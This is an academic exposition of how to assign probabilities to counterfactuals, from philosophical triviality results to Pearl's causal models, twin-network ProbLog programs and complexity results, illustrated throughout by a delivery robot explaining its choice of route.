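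The next candidate is imaging, which Lewis introduced in 1976. Ordinary conditioning on A throws out every world where A is false and scales up the rest. A robot that knows it took the lift has nothing left to scale up. Imaging throws nothing out. It moves the probability of each world to the nearest world where A is true:

P(B // A) = the sum of P(w) over all worlds w whose nearest A-world is a B-world.

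The robot assigns 0.66 of its credence to worlds where the corridor is busy. That share moves to worlds with the same crowd where the robot takes the corridor and arrives late. The other 0.34 moves to worlds where the robot takes a clear corridor and arrives on time, so lateness gets a credence of 0.66.

This simple version needs a single nearest world, which a coin that nobody tossed does not provide. Peter Gärdenfors, in 1982, let each world's probability spread over several A-worlds instead of moving to one. If ι(B | A, w) is the share of w's probability that goes to B-worlds,

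P(B // A) = Σ P(w) · ι(B | A, w).

Half the probability of a world with an untossed fair coin then moves to worlds where the coin is tossed and lands heads, and half to worlds where it lands tails. The formula doesn't specify how to divide the probability. People usually divide it according to the chances of the outcomes, which makes imaging the same as Skyrms's calculation.

The last candidate divides the possibilities into causal hypotheses K₁, K₂ and so on, each of which specifies the circumstances that bear on B and that A would not affect. Within one hypothesis, supposing A as a fact and supposing it as a departure from the facts come to the same thing, so ordinary conditional probability will do. One then averages:

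P(B // A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) · P(B | A and Kᵢ).

The robot's hypotheses are "busy" and "clear". Their weights, 0.66 and 0.34, must come from its credences after the alarm. The conditional probabilities, 1 and 0, must come from its credences before the trip, because it now gives the corridor a probability of 0. The answer is again 0.66. An engineer who left out the crowd and used a single hypothesis covering every case would get 0.05.

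Schwarz shows that expected chance and the causal partition are both special cases of the spread-out form of imaging, so their agreement about the robot is weak evidence that 0.66 is right. They agree because whoever applied them chose each time to hold the crowd fixed.

Bradley (2016), in *Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals*, identifies a condition under which that decision is safe. He derives Skyrms's thesis from the Ramsey test and assumptions about chance, including that supposing A does not change one's credences about the conditional chances. This assumption can fail when whatever brings A about is correlated with the factors that set those chances. Suppose that only a crowd at the lift ever makes the robot take the corridor, and that such a crowd usually spills into the corridor. Then supposing that the robot took the corridor may give some reason to think the corridor was busy,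 and 0.66 would be too low.

### Lewis's proof and its extension to chance

Lewis proved in 1976 that the indicative version of the Ramsey test, which sets P(if A, B) equal to P(B | A), cannot hold for every rational credence function. The proof assumes that rational people remain rational when they learn something by ordinary conditioning, and that "A and B" and "A and not B" both have nonzero probability.

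1. Credence in the conditional is an average over B and not-B: P(if A, B) = P(if A, B | B) · P(B) + P(if A, B | not B) · P(not B).
2. Someone who learns B has credence 1 in B given A, so by the test they have credence 1 in "if A, B".
3. Someone who learns that B is false has credence 0 in B given A, and so credence 0 in "if A, B".
4. Therefore P(if A, B) = 1 · P(B) + 0 · P(not B) = P(B). By the test, P(B | A) = P(B).

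So no antecedent changes the probability of its consequent. For a fair die, the probability of a one is 1/6, but given an odd number it is 1/3. The test would make these equal. Philosophers call this a triviality result, because only very uninteresting credence functions satisfy the equation.

The proof does not carry over directly to counterfactuals, because learning B does not raise P(B // A) to 1. A robot that learns it was late taking the lift does not thereby learn that it would have been late taking the corridor. In 2012 Williams avoided this problem by applying the proof to chances. Suppose someone starts with no evidence and then learns the chances. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, people should match their credences to known chances, so this person's credence in a counterfactual should equal the chance that it is true. Under Skyrms's thesis, that credence should also equal the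 chance of B given A. The two chances are therefore equal, and Lewis's four steps apply with chance in place of credence.

Schwarz replies that Williams's other assumptions already conflict with one another. Lewis's Principal Principle, which matches credences to chances, implies that any chance function gives probability 1 to its being the current chance function. If chances also change by conditioning, later chance functions still give probability 1 to everything that earlier ones did, including the claim that the earlier function is current. This contradiction doesn't depend on any assumption about counterfactuals. Repairing the Principal Principle removes it and also blocks Williams's proof.

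### Schultheis's argument, line by line

Schultheis has a shorter argument that does not use the Principal Principle. Let C be the counterfactual "if A had been true, B would have been true", and let c be the chance of B given A at the relevant time. By Skyrms's thesis, P(C) is the expected value of c.

1. Anyone certain of C must be certain that c = 1, because numbers between 0 and 1 average to 1 only if they are all 1.
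2. Anyone certain that C is false must be certain that c = 0, and so must give no credence to c = 1.
3. Take someone who is unsure about C and who would remain rational on learning it. By line 1, P(c = 1 | C) = 1.
4. The same person would remain rational on learning that C is false. By line 2, P(c = 1 | not C) = 0.
5. Averaging over C and its negation, P(c = 1) = 1 · P(C) + 0 · P(not C) = P(C).
6. By Skyrms's thesis, P(C) is the expected value of c. So P(c = 1) equals the expected value of c.
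7. The expected value of c is P(c = 1) plus something extra for every value between 0 and 1 that has any credence. Line 6 leaves no room for the extra, so the person must be certain that c is either 0 or 1.

For the noon coin, the expected chance of heads is 0.45. The credence that the chance of heads was 1 is zero, because the chance was either 0.3 or 0.6. Line 6 equates these two quantities, so it implies that 0.45 = 0.

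The original delivery robot example avoids the problem. The chance of being late in the corridor was either 0 or 1, depending on the crowd, so both sides of line 6 are 0.66. The ordinary proposition "the corridor was busy" is also true in exactly the cases where the robot would have been late, and its probability is 0.66. The problem arises when a busy corridor delays the robot with a chance of 0.9. The expected chance is then 0.59, but the robot is certain that the chance was not 1.

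Lewis showed in 1976 that if each world has a single nearest A-world, imaging gives exactly the probability that Stalnaker's truth condition is met, and the subjunctive equation holds for every credence function. He also proved a partial converse, that under modest assumptions the equation can hold for every credence function only if complete information about the world would settle every counterfactual. The triviality results are therefore a problem for people who think chance or vagueness leaves some counterfactuals unsettled.

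### "Would" and "might" again

The proof in Santorio's *General Triviality for Counterfactuals* makes no assumptions about chance, so it is a problem for the Ramsey test however one defines the supposition. Its conclusion is that credence in "if A, would B" must equal credence in "if A, might B". The table shortens these to "would B" and "might B".

| Assumption | What it requires | Who might give it up |
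|---|---|---|
| Subjunctive Ramsey test | Credence in "would B" equals P(B // A) | Lewis, and Leitgeb, who keeps the two quantities apart |
| Additivity | P(B // A) + P(not B // A) = 1 | Anyone who exempts suppositions from the rules of probability |
| Nonzero | Given "might B", "would B" has some credence | Lewis, for whom the coin might land tails though it is false that it would |
| Upper bound | Certainty that "might not B" is false brings certainty of "would B" | Someone who lets "would" depend on an A-world picked at random, however remote |
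| Non-contradiction | If A is possible, "would not B" excludes "would B" | Hardly anyone; every standard logic of conditionals has it |
| Closure | A rational person who learns by conditioning stays rational | Those who think that learning changes what the sentence means, and so restrict its use |

The proof then runs as follows.

1. Suppose someone gives some credence to "would not B" and "might B" being true together, and then learns "would not B". By closure they are still rational, and they still give "might B" some credence. By Nonzero, they must give "would B" some credence too. But they are certain of "would not B", which excludes it. So the combination has no credence to begin with.
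2. All the credence in "would not B" therefore belongs to cases where "might B" is false. By closure and the upper bound, anyone who learned that "might B" is false would be certain of "would not B". So P(would not B) = 1 − P(might B).
3. By the Ramsey test and additivity, P(would B) = 1 − P(would not B).
4. Putting these together, P(would B) = P(might B).

Anyone who is sure that the untossed coin might have landed tails must then be sure that it would have landed tails. For the robot with the chancy corridor, if "might" is read as concerning the corridor, "I might have been late" is true whenever the corridor was busy. That statement gets 0.66 and "I would have been late" gets 0.59, but the proof implies that the two values must be equal.

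Rejecting Nonzero does not help Lewis keep the Ramsey test, because he also accepts duality, which ties "would" directly to "might" and gives step 2 without the intermediate steps. Santorio allows exceptions to Nonzero. If someone had picked a real number at random between 0 and 1, it might have been exactly 0.5, though the probability that it would have been is zero. Nonzero still looks sound for many cases involving coins and dice.

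Stalnaker's supporters can say that "might" only expresses the speaker's ignorance. Santorio considers this view outdated and doubts that it would help, since related triviality results affect statements about what may be true for all one knows. If "might" also had a reading on which Nonzero fails, we should be able to hear it. But nobody can comfortably be certain that the coin might have landed tails while giving zero credence to the claim that it would have.

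### A coin that someone tossed anyway

The proofs show that general principles conflict with one another. Morgenbesser's coin, an old example that Bradley discusses at length, raises a problem for Skyrms's thesis with a single number. Ann turns down a bet that a fair coin will land heads. The toss is truly chancy, and her betting would have had no effect on it. The coin lands heads, and a friend tells her, "If you had bet on heads, you would have won."

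Most people agree with the friend and would give the remark a credence of 1. But just before the toss, her chance of winning, given that she bet, was one half. One head is no evidence that the coin was unfair, so the expected chance remains one half even after reflection.

Dorothy Edgington defends the way people judge this case, and Bradley agrees with her. A critic could say that people are mistaken, perhaps because they treat the coin as if hidden conditions had settled the outcome in advance, so that seeing heads would reveal those conditions. Edgington replies that correcting this supposed mistake would license magical thinking. Suppose someone holds the winning ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and says, "I'm glad I rubbed my rabbit's foot, because otherwise I would have lost." If the actual draw is irrelevant, the remark is almost certainly true.

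Schwarz adds a case in which the speaker does not know whether the antecedent is false. A cat spent the night in one of two laboratory rooms. The chance of a fatal dose of radiation was 0.99 in room 1 and 0.98 in room 2. In the morning the cat walks out unharmed. Expected chance gives "it would have died if it had stayed in room 2" a value of 0.98. But the cat may well have been in room 2, and if it was, it survived there. If the rooms were equally likely to begin with, its survival makes room 2 twice as likely as room 1, so the credence that it would have survived in room 2 should be at least two thirds.

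An explainer often has this sort of information because it speaks after the event. Suppose that a door at the far end of the corridor locks at random on half of all mornings, at 9:05, whatever the robot does. A camera shows that it locked on the morning in question, which would have delayed the robot until 9:30. At 9:02 the chance of this delay was one half, but by the time the manager asks, the robot should be certain that it would have been late. The record given earlier for the robot's sentence keeps everything as it was up to 9:02 but leaves out what came later. It must be amended to include later events that the choice of route did not affect.

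Edgington proposed a fix along these lines in 2004. One takes the earlier conditional chance but updates it on S, the facts from the time between the antecedent and the consequent that are causally independent of the antecedent and affect the chance of the consequent:

P(A > B) = the expected value of Ch(B | A and S),

where A > B is short for the counterfactual. The requirement of causal independence is essential. Suppose Jim put his money into housing and got rich, while ostrich futures collapsed. Without the requirement, one could add "Jim got rich" to S and conclude that he would have got rich from ostriches.

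Bradley objects that the requirement is too strict when the antecedent is true. If someone tossed the coin and it landed heads, "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" should get a credence of 1. But heads depends causally on the toss, so Edgington's rule excludes it from S, and the value stays at one half. An explainer that describes alternatives the robot did not take will rarely face this case, but a user who is unsure what the robot did could easily raise it.

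### Ways to keep a version of the test

Bradley's own proposal replaces chance with the credences of an imaginary expert, who reasons without error and knows everything that anyone could know at the time of speaking. Credence in the counterfactual should equal one's expectation of the expert's conditional credence:

P(A > B) = Σ P(Ex = π) · π(B | A),

where Ex is the expert's credence function, whatever it may be, and π ranges over the possibilities. After the toss, the expert knows that the coin landed heads and is certain that a bet on heads would have won, so Ann should be certain as well. The expert also knows whether the corridor was busy. The robot does not, and its expectation of the expert's credence is 0.66.

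The expert knows the robot took the lift, so her conditional credences about the corridor cannot be calculated by dividing one probability by another, and Bradley has to treat them as basic. He argues that we can still work them out in cases like Jim's, because the market did not depend on what Jim did. This argument is convincing, but it relies on the same judgment of causal independence that Edgington's rule requires, and the expert does not help us make that judgment.

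Schultheis lets the context decide what to keep. Let P₀ be a reasonable credence function before any evidence, E the speaker's total evidence, and E⁻ the part of it that the speaker holds fixed when supposing A. If π is a hypothesis about what the initial chances were, then Schultheis's principle is

P₀(A > B | E and Ch = π) = π(B | A and E⁻).

The robot holds the alarm fixed, but not the lift or its punctual arrival. The principle then gives 0.66 if whatever puts the robot in the corridor is unrelated to the crowd. Ann holds the toss fixed and gets 1. Dorr (2024) treats her case similarly, as a context in which people hold fixed more than the history up to the time of the bet.

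The principle also stops the triviality argument. When someone learns C, their evidence grows, and the part they hold fixed may grow too. The same words then express a different proposition from the one they learned. The principle applies only to the new proposition, so lines 3 and 4 no longer follow. A similar restriction on Nonzero would stop the first step of Santorio's proof.

Bas van Fraassen and Andrew Bacon have built models in which a context-bound version of the indicative test holds, which is a reason to think that some such principle is consistent. In Schultheis's simplified account of these models, "if A, B" is true relative to an ordering of worlds if the first world in the ordering where A is true is also one where B is true. If there are three equally likely worlds, with A true at worlds 1 and 2 and B true only at world 1, then "if A, B" is true on three of the six possible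 orderings. That proportion, one half, equals the probability of B given A.

Santorio objects that counterfactuals, unlike indicatives, are not about anyone's state of knowledge, so there is no obvious reason for their meaning to shift when someone learns something. Schultheis disagrees, because what people hold fixed is part of what they know. Ordinary disagreement favours Santorio. If the robot says it is 66% confident that it would have been late, and the manager has seen footage of an empty corridor, she will tell the robot it is mistaken. They seem to be discussing one claim about which she knows more, whereas on Schultheis's view they may be discussing different propositions.

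Moss's approach is more limited because, according to Schultheis, it derives a version of Skyrms's thesis from the Principal Principle only for subjunctives about the future, such as "if I were to drop this plate, it would break". People normally have no information about the outcome of a chancy process before it happens, so cases like Morgenbesser's coin cannot arise. The result applies to sentences about the past only if "if I had dropped it, it would have broken" expresses the same proposition as the sentence about the future. That is plausible for the plate, but it fails to capture what Ann learned from the toss.

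Santorio (2025) argues in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities* that Skyrms's thesis is wrong to use conditional chance. Santorio's own "counterfactual chance thesis" equates the probability of a counterfactual with the chance that the consequent has under the counterfactual supposition of the antecedent. He argues that philosophers have wrongly identified these hypothetical chances with conditional ones. The two differ in the robot example. Before the alarm, the statistical chance that the robot would be late given that it took the corridor was 0.05, but the chance that it would be late if something had forced it into the corridor was 0.30. Because both sides of Santorio's thesis involve a counterfactual supposition, a programmer still needs another way to work out the hypothetical chance.

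### Probability without a proposition

All the triviality proofs treat the counterfactual as a proposition, something a person could learn or combine with other propositions. In a 2007 address, also called *Counterfactuals*, Edgington denies that it is one. In her view, a counterfactual judgment is a judgment about the consequent under a supposition, usually about how likely it was at some earlier time that B would happen, given A. The judgment can be confident or hesitant, and good or bad, without any further fact making it true.

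She compares conditional probability with the word "most". "Most deliveries by the corridor are late" is about corridor deliveries, and in general it can't be restated as "most deliveries are X" for any property X. For example, "most deliveries either avoid the corridor or are late" has a different meaning, since it could be true simply because most deliveries go by lift. Similarly, no proposition has a probability that always equals the probability of B given A.

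If Edgington is right, nobody can learn C, and the proofs cannot start. Skyrms avoided the proofs in a similar way. Bradley notes that Skyrms was impressed enough by Lewis's result to call his own quantity a "basic assertability value" rather than a probability of truth. Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer give a grammatical reason for doing without the proposition. On their account, the "if" in "it is 66% probable that if I had taken the corridor, I would have been late" limits the cases the 66% covers, so the sentence assigns a probability to being late, not to a conditional.

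The drawback of Edgington's view is that people do treat counterfactuals as things that can be true. They deny them, join them with "and", and put them inside other conditionals, and the view needs a separate explanation of each practice. This may be a reason to keep treating counterfactuals as propositions, but the positive case for doing so also has a gap. Schwarz finds no formal obstacle to supposing that there are brute facts about how untossed coins would have landed, but he cannot see why knowing that a coin is fair should oblige anyone to give such a fact a probability of exactly one half. Leitgeb, who thinks that counterfactuals have truth conditions, holds that the difference between probable truth and acceptability under a supposition does not matter for plain assertions.

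### Storing the calculation

A system that only has to assign a number to "I would have been late by the corridor" can therefore use the calculation before this dispute is settled. It lists the circumstances that affect lateness and that the choice of route would not have changed, including any that arose after the choice. For each one, it multiplies its current credence in those circumstances by the chance of being late in the corridor under them, then adds the products. Accounts that incorporate the Ramsey test give the same result whenever they use the same list.

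The system should not store the sentence in its database as a fact with a probability of 0.59, because that leads to the inconsistency in Schultheis's argument. Suppose it does store the sentence this way, in the version where a busy corridor has a 0.9 chance of delaying it, and the manager then remarks, "You're right, you would have been late." The software marks the sentence as certain. Since a clear corridor never causes a delay, it infers that the corridor was busy. The next time someone asks, it repeats the calculation from a busy corridor and gets 0.9 for a sentence it has just recorded as certain.

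The system can avoid it by storing the evidence about the crowd and the chances of delay, and recalculating the value for each question. If the manager says the robot would have been late, the system should ask what she saw. Footage of a packed corridor would raise the credence in "busy" to nearly 1 and the value to about 0.9, while footage showing the robot's path physically blocked would raise the value to 1.

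## Computing the value from a causal model

To get 0.66, the robot needs a list of the circumstances that affect lateness and would not have changed if it had taken a different route. So far, someone who understood the building has written that list by hand. A structural causal model replaces the list with equations that specify what depends on what, so a program can work out what a different route would have changed. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a model, when fully specified, directly determines the answers to counterfactual questions.

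### Equations and interventions

A structural causal model consists of background factors, a probability distribution over them, and an equation for every other variable that determines its value from its causes. The equations are deterministic, so all the uncertainty is about the background factors. Social scientists have long used models like this, and Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* traces them to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. This section uses Judea Pearl's version.

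The delivery robot needs four background factors, all independent of one another:

| Background factor | Probability |
|---|---|
| *Busy*: the corridor is busy | 0.3 |
| *Detect*: the sensor would react to a busy corridor | 0.9 |
| *False alarm*: the sensor would react to a clear corridor | 0.2 |
| *Lift delay*: the lift would make the robot late | 0.1 |

It also needs three equations:

- alarm := (busy and detect) or (not busy and false alarm)
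- corridor := not alarm
- late := (corridor and busy) or (not corridor and lift delay)

The sign := means that the left side gets its value from the right side. One cannot rearrange these equations as in algebra, because crowds set off the alarm, not the reverse. "Took the lift" means the same as "not corridor", so it has no equation of its own.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant. The intervention do(corridor = true) replaces "corridor := not alarm" with "corridor := true". The other two equations stay the same, so a busy corridor still usually sets off the alarm, but the route no longer depends on the alarm.

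This is straightforward only if the equations have exactly one solution for each setting of the background factors, both before and after any intervention. Halpern gives the example of X := Y and Y := X, where each variable can be 0 or 1. These equations have two solutions, one where both variables are 0 and one where both are 1. A model without feedback, in which no variable affects itself through others, always has exactly one solution.

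### Abduction, action, prediction

Pearl's procedure for evaluating a counterfactual has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Update the probabilities of the background factors on everything observed.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for the antecedent's variable with the value that the antecedent gives it.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the altered equations for each setting of the background factors, and add up the updated probabilities of the settings in which the consequent is true.

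The robot observed that the alarm sounded, that it took the lift and that it was on time. Four yes-or-no factors have 16 possible settings, and only four of those settings agree with these observations. None of the four includes a lift delay, so each product below ends with 0.9, the probability of no delay.

| Corridor | Detect | False alarm | Probability before the trip | After abduction | Late if made to take the corridor? |
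|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Yes | Yes | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0486 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Busy | Yes | No | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.1944 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Clear | Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.1134 | 0.31 | No |
| Clear | No | Yes | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0126 | 0.03 | No |

The four probabilities add up to 0.369, and dividing each by this total gives the updated values. The action step then sets the route to the corridor, which makes the robot late in the first two rows. Their updated probabilities add up to 0.243/0.369, or about 0.66. This equals P(busy | alarm) = 0.27/0.41, because the factor of 0.9 for the lift cancels.

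Abduction has to keep the whole table, not just a new probability for each factor. The factors were independent before the alarm tripped but no longer are, since a clear corridor now implies a false alarm. A program that stored only the separate values (0.66 for busy, 0.97 for detect and 0.47 for false alarm) and treated them as independent would calculate a probability of about 0.80 that the alarm had sounded, although the alarm certainly did.

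The calculation avoids division by zero because it divides only by 0.369, the probability of what actually happened, and never conditions on the corridor trip. In *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber describes the difference between conditioning and intervening as the difference between learning that something is true and learning that someone made it true. He also shows that intervening gives the same probabilities as imaging in models without feedback. The equation for lateness also covers corridor trips on alarm mornings, which never occur in the log, so the person who wrote the equation needs some other reason to believe it holds there.

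Skipping abduction gives 0.30, the figure for a typical morning, which is too low for this one. It can also give a figure that is too high. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2023) adapts an example from Pearl in which a road is slippery if it rains or if a sprinkler is on. The sprinkler runs only in spring and summer. The probability of rain is 0.1 in spring and summer and 0.6 in autumn and winter, and the two halves of the year are equally likely. Someone sees that the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery. Because the sprinkler is on, it must be spring or summer, so the probability that the road would have been slippery with the sprinkler off is 0.1. Switching the sprinkler off without using that evidence gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

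Evidence from after the choice of route also belongs in the abduction step. The random locking of the door at 9:05 becomes a fifth background factor, and camera footage of the locked door raises its probability from 0.5 to 1.

Chance in the corridor is harder to model, because the model's equations cannot contain a 90% chance. The usual solution is to add another background factor, *hold-up*, with probability 0.9, and make the robot late when the corridor is busy and there is a hold-up. The answer is then 0.66 × 0.9, or 0.59, as before. But it is not obvious what a hold-up corresponds to in reality. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, reports that Pearl assumes such factors can always have a realistic interpretation. The statistician Philip Dawid denies this, and thinks counterfactuals are meaningless where no such interpretation exists. Beckers agrees with Dawid that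 some of these factors are fictions, but still gives a way to calculate the counterfactuals directly from equations that contain probabilities.

His method requires a model that includes every cause of every variable. In such a model, the results a variable would have had under different settings are independent of one another. The robot's good luck in the lift is therefore no evidence about its luck in the corridor, and the answer is again 0.59. Complete models are hard to find, but Beckers points out that they are available for many systems that people have built, including computer programs and AI systems. There may be a complete model of a robot's control software, though probably not of the building it works in.

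### The robot as a program

ProbLog is a programming language in which some facts hold only with a stated probability. The line "0.3::busy." means that the corridor is busy with probability 0.3. In a rule, ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and "\\+" means "not". Each background factor becomes a fact and each equation becomes one or more rules:

```
0.3::busy.  0.9::detect.  0.2::false_alarm.  0.1::lift_delay.

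alarm :- busy, detect.
alarm :- \+busy, false_alarm.
corridor :- \+alarm.
late :- corridor, busy.
late :- \+corridor, lift_delay.
```

One might try to intervene on this program by replacing the third rule with the plain fact "corridor." and then entering what the robot observed. But the altered program makes the corridor trip certain, while the evidence includes the robot's not having taken it. The evidence then has probability zero, and the division fails as it did at the start. Kiesel and colleagues avoid this with the twin network, a method that Balke and Pearl devised for causal models in 1994. They copy the rules, so that one copy can hold the evidence and the other the intervention:

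```
0.3::busy.  0.9::detect.  0.2::false_alarm.  0.1::lift_delay.

% what happened
alarm_e :- busy, detect.
alarm_e :- \+busy, false_alarm.
corridor_e :- \+alarm_e.
late_e :- corridor_e, busy.
late_e :- \+corridor_e, lift_delay.

% what would have happened
alarm_i :- busy, detect.
alarm_i :- \+busy, false_alarm.
corridor_i.
late_i :- corridor_i, busy.
late_i :- \+corridor_i, lift_delay.

evidence(alarm_e, true).
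evidence(corridor_e, false).
evidence(late_e, false).
query(late_i).
```

The answer is 0.6585, which rounds to 0.66. The two copies share the facts in the first line, so evidence about the real morning also changes the probabilities in the imagined one. If a programmer copied those facts along with the rules, the evidence would no longer affect the imagined morning, and the answer would be 0.30.

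The twin program and its query are ordinary ProbLog, so existing solvers can run them. Kiesel and colleagues prove that the twin program gives the same answer as Pearl's three steps, provided the rules have exactly one solution for every setting of the facts and every intervention. Rules without feedback meet this condition.

The proof concerns the program as written, but a program learned from data may reproduce every observed frequency and still contain the wrong rules. *Would life be more interesting if I were in AI?* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2023) describes two programs that assign the same probabilities to treatment and recovery. For an untreated patient who recovered, the probability that he would also have recovered with treatment is 1 under one program and 0.7 under the other.

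*Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) describes a newer method that uses only one copy of the program. It deletes the rules for the antecedent's variable and puts a fixed value wherever other rules mention that variable. On randomly generated test programs, this took about 65% as long as the twin method. But the published algorithm can give wrong answers, depending on which evidence is entered. For the robot, it gives 0.66 if the only evidence is the alarm. If one also enters the robot's punctual arrival, the answer is 0, because the single variable "late" has to represent both the real trip and the imagined one. If one enters the route but not the alarm, the answer is 0.30, because the algorithm has deleted the rule that links the route to the alarm. The twin program gives the right answer in all three cases.

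### Axioms and computing costs

The three steps require a complete model. Someone who has only part of one may want to know which counterfactual statements follow from others whatever the equations are. Three principles, which David Galles and Pearl named in the 1990s, do most of the work:

- **Effectiveness:** if one sets a variable to a value, it has that value.
- **Composition:** if a variable would have had a certain value anyway, also setting it to that value changes nothing else.
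- **Reversibility:** if setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w, then Y equals y when one sets neither.

Composition provides an easy test for software. The robot took the lift and was on time, so if something had forced it to take the lift, it would also have been on time. Replacing "corridor_i." in the twin program with a rule that makes it false should therefore give "late_i" a probability of 0, whereas a program that skips abduction gives 0.1.

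Galles and Pearl had proved a completeness result for models in which the causal order of the variables is known. Halpern extended it to all models whose equations always have exactly one solution. The three principles, together with the ordinary rules of logic and two axioms that give each variable exactly one value, suffice to prove every statement in his language that is true in all such models. For models without feedback, an axiom that rules out circular influence can replace reversibility. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) adds a condition that the earlier work had missed, that Y and W must be different variables. If they could be the same, effectiveness would satisfy both conditions of reversibility for every value, and one could prove that Y had all its possible values at once.

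These axioms contain no probabilities. Ibeling and Icard (2020), in *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy*, combine axioms like these with the rules of probability and arithmetic, and prove that the resulting system is complete for statements that compare probabilities of counterfactuals. Their proof covers conclusions from finitely many premises. *Strongly complete axiomatization for a logic with probabilistic interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) presents a strongly complete system for a related language, meaning that its completeness also covers conclusions from infinitely many premises.

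In a fully specified model, computing a counterfactual with the usual methods takes, at worst, roughly the square of the time needed for an ordinary probability, so a model that is easy to use for ordinary questions stays manageable for counterfactuals. These methods take time that grows exponentially with treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a simple tree. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) proves that if the original network has treewidth w, its twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1.

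Squaring can still be a problem in a large model. Kiesel and colleagues timed their solver on programs that describe a random walk through a network with traps, with a limit of 30 minutes per query. The solver completed many more queries when they first simplified the program using the evidence than when they used the evidence only at the end, so an explainer with a detailed log has some advantage. Interventions that made something false tended to speed up the solver, while those that made something true could slow it down.

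The computation becomes much harder when no model is given and the task is to decide whether *any* model could make a set of statements true. An AI system might face this problem when checking whether all its explanations could be true together. Halpern shows that the problem is NP-complete even without probabilities, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander et al., 2024) studies statements that use a compact notation to sum probabilities over all the values of a variable. It shows that, given standard assumptions about complexity, the problem is harder for interventions than for ordinary probabilities, and harder still for counterfactuals. If the statements may also multiply probabilities, the problem is equally hard for all three.

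The problem is more tractable in small cases. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) gives a method for statements that only add probabilities. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the statements if the number of variables and the number of values each can take are both fixed. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (Bläser and Dörfler, 2025) analyzes how hard the problem is when one knows in advance which variables affect which, as the designer of an explainer often would.

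### How the answer goes wrong

All these guarantees assume the model is right. The most troublesome mistake is leaving out a common cause. Suppose that on half the mornings when the alarm sounds in a clear corridor, cleaners have parked a trolley there. The trolley always sets off the sensor, and it would also have made the robot late. Before the trip, the probability of a clear corridor and an alarm was 0.14, which now splits into 0.07 with a trolley and 0.07 without. The probability that the robot would have been late becomes (0.27 + 0.07)/0.41, or about 0.83, while the original model still gives 0.66.

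The manager cannot detect this mistake from the robot's log, because the trolley always sets off the alarm and so the robot never meets it in the corridor. She would have to send the robot down the corridor on some mornings when the alarm sounded, and it would be late on 83% of them. Other missing causes are easier to spot because they make supposedly independent factors vary together. For example, if the cleaners also held the lift doors open, lift delays would be more common on mornings when a camera showed a trolley in the corridor.

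Another mistake is to include two variables that cannot be set independently. Suppose a designer gives the lift its own equation, "lift := alarm", and makes the robot late if it is in the lift and the lift is delayed, or if it is not in the lift and the corridor is busy. Setting "corridor" to true has no effect on "lift", which stays true because the alarm sounded. The imagined robot is then in both places at once, and it is on time because the lift was not delayed, so the probability that it would have been late is computed as 0. The designer can catch this by computing the probability, in the altered copy, that the robot is in both the corridor and the lift, which should be 0 but is 1. Beckers excludes such models by requiring that every combination of values make sense.

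Sequences of actions create the same difficulty. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, consider a robot that picks up an object and later drops it. If the robot had never picked up the object, it could not have dropped it. Their method goes through the remaining actions in order and removes any that are no longer possible. A delivery robot's log needs similar treatment, since removing the robot's entry into the lift means its exit must be removed too.

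An equation that runs in the wrong causal direction can fit the data perfectly. Ibeling and Icard give a minimal example with two models. In the first, a coin toss determines X and X determines Y. In the second, the toss determines Y and Y determines X. X and Y are always equal in both, so no observation can distinguish the models. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 for certain in the first model and with probability one half in the second.

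For the robot, suppose the software models the crowd as an effect of the alarm rather than its cause. The alarm sounds with probability 0.41, and the corridor is then busy with probability 0.66 if it sounds and 0.05 if it does not. This model matches every observed frequency and still gives 0.66 for "if I had taken the corridor". For "if the alarm had failed to sound, I would have been late", the correct model leaves the crowd unchanged and gives 0.66, whereas the reversed model makes the corridor probably clear and gives 0.05. The mistake appears only when the antecedent concerns the alarm, so testing explanations about the route will not reveal it. Unplugging the sensor for a few weeks will reveal it, because the crowds will still come when there is no alarm.

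Finally, the model may be right but the evidence incomplete. Suppose a counter at the corridor door recorded very few people that morning, and that such a low count occurs on 10% of busy mornings and 80% of clear ones, whether or not the alarm sounds. The value should then be (0.27 × 0.1)/(0.27 × 0.1 + 0.14 × 0.8), or about 0.19. A robot that ignored the counter would still report 0.66 and defend its choice of the lift much too strongly. Checking the equations will not reveal the problem, because they contain no mistake, and the robot will pass the composition test as long as it has entered its route and its arrival. The remedy is to add each relevant record from the log to the evidence in turn, and to include any that changes the answer in the abduction step. This may require adding a variable to the model first, as with the counter.

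## Bounding the value when the evidence does not fix it

Enough trials would reveal most of the mistakes just described, including the missing trolley. But some counterfactuals remain uncertain however many trials the manager runs, because each trip uses only one route, and the counterfactual is about what would have happened on another route that same morning.

### Two lifts and a hidden coin

Suppose another building has two lifts, numbered 0 and 1. X is the number of the lift the robot takes, and Y is 1 if it arrives on time and 0 if it is late. Each morning a hidden fair coin, U, comes up 0 or 1, and whoever picks the lift does not know how it landed. Two models fit this building:

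- **Y = U.** The lifts share a power supply. When U is 1, both lifts are on time, and when U is 0, both are late.
- **Y = X xor U.** ("Xor" gives 1 when two values differ and 0 when they match.) A caretaker always occupies the lift whose number is U, so only the other lift is on time.

In both models, each lift is on time on half of all mornings, whether the robot picks the lift or someone picks for it. So neither a log of the robot's trips nor a trial that sends it up one lift at a time can distinguish the models.

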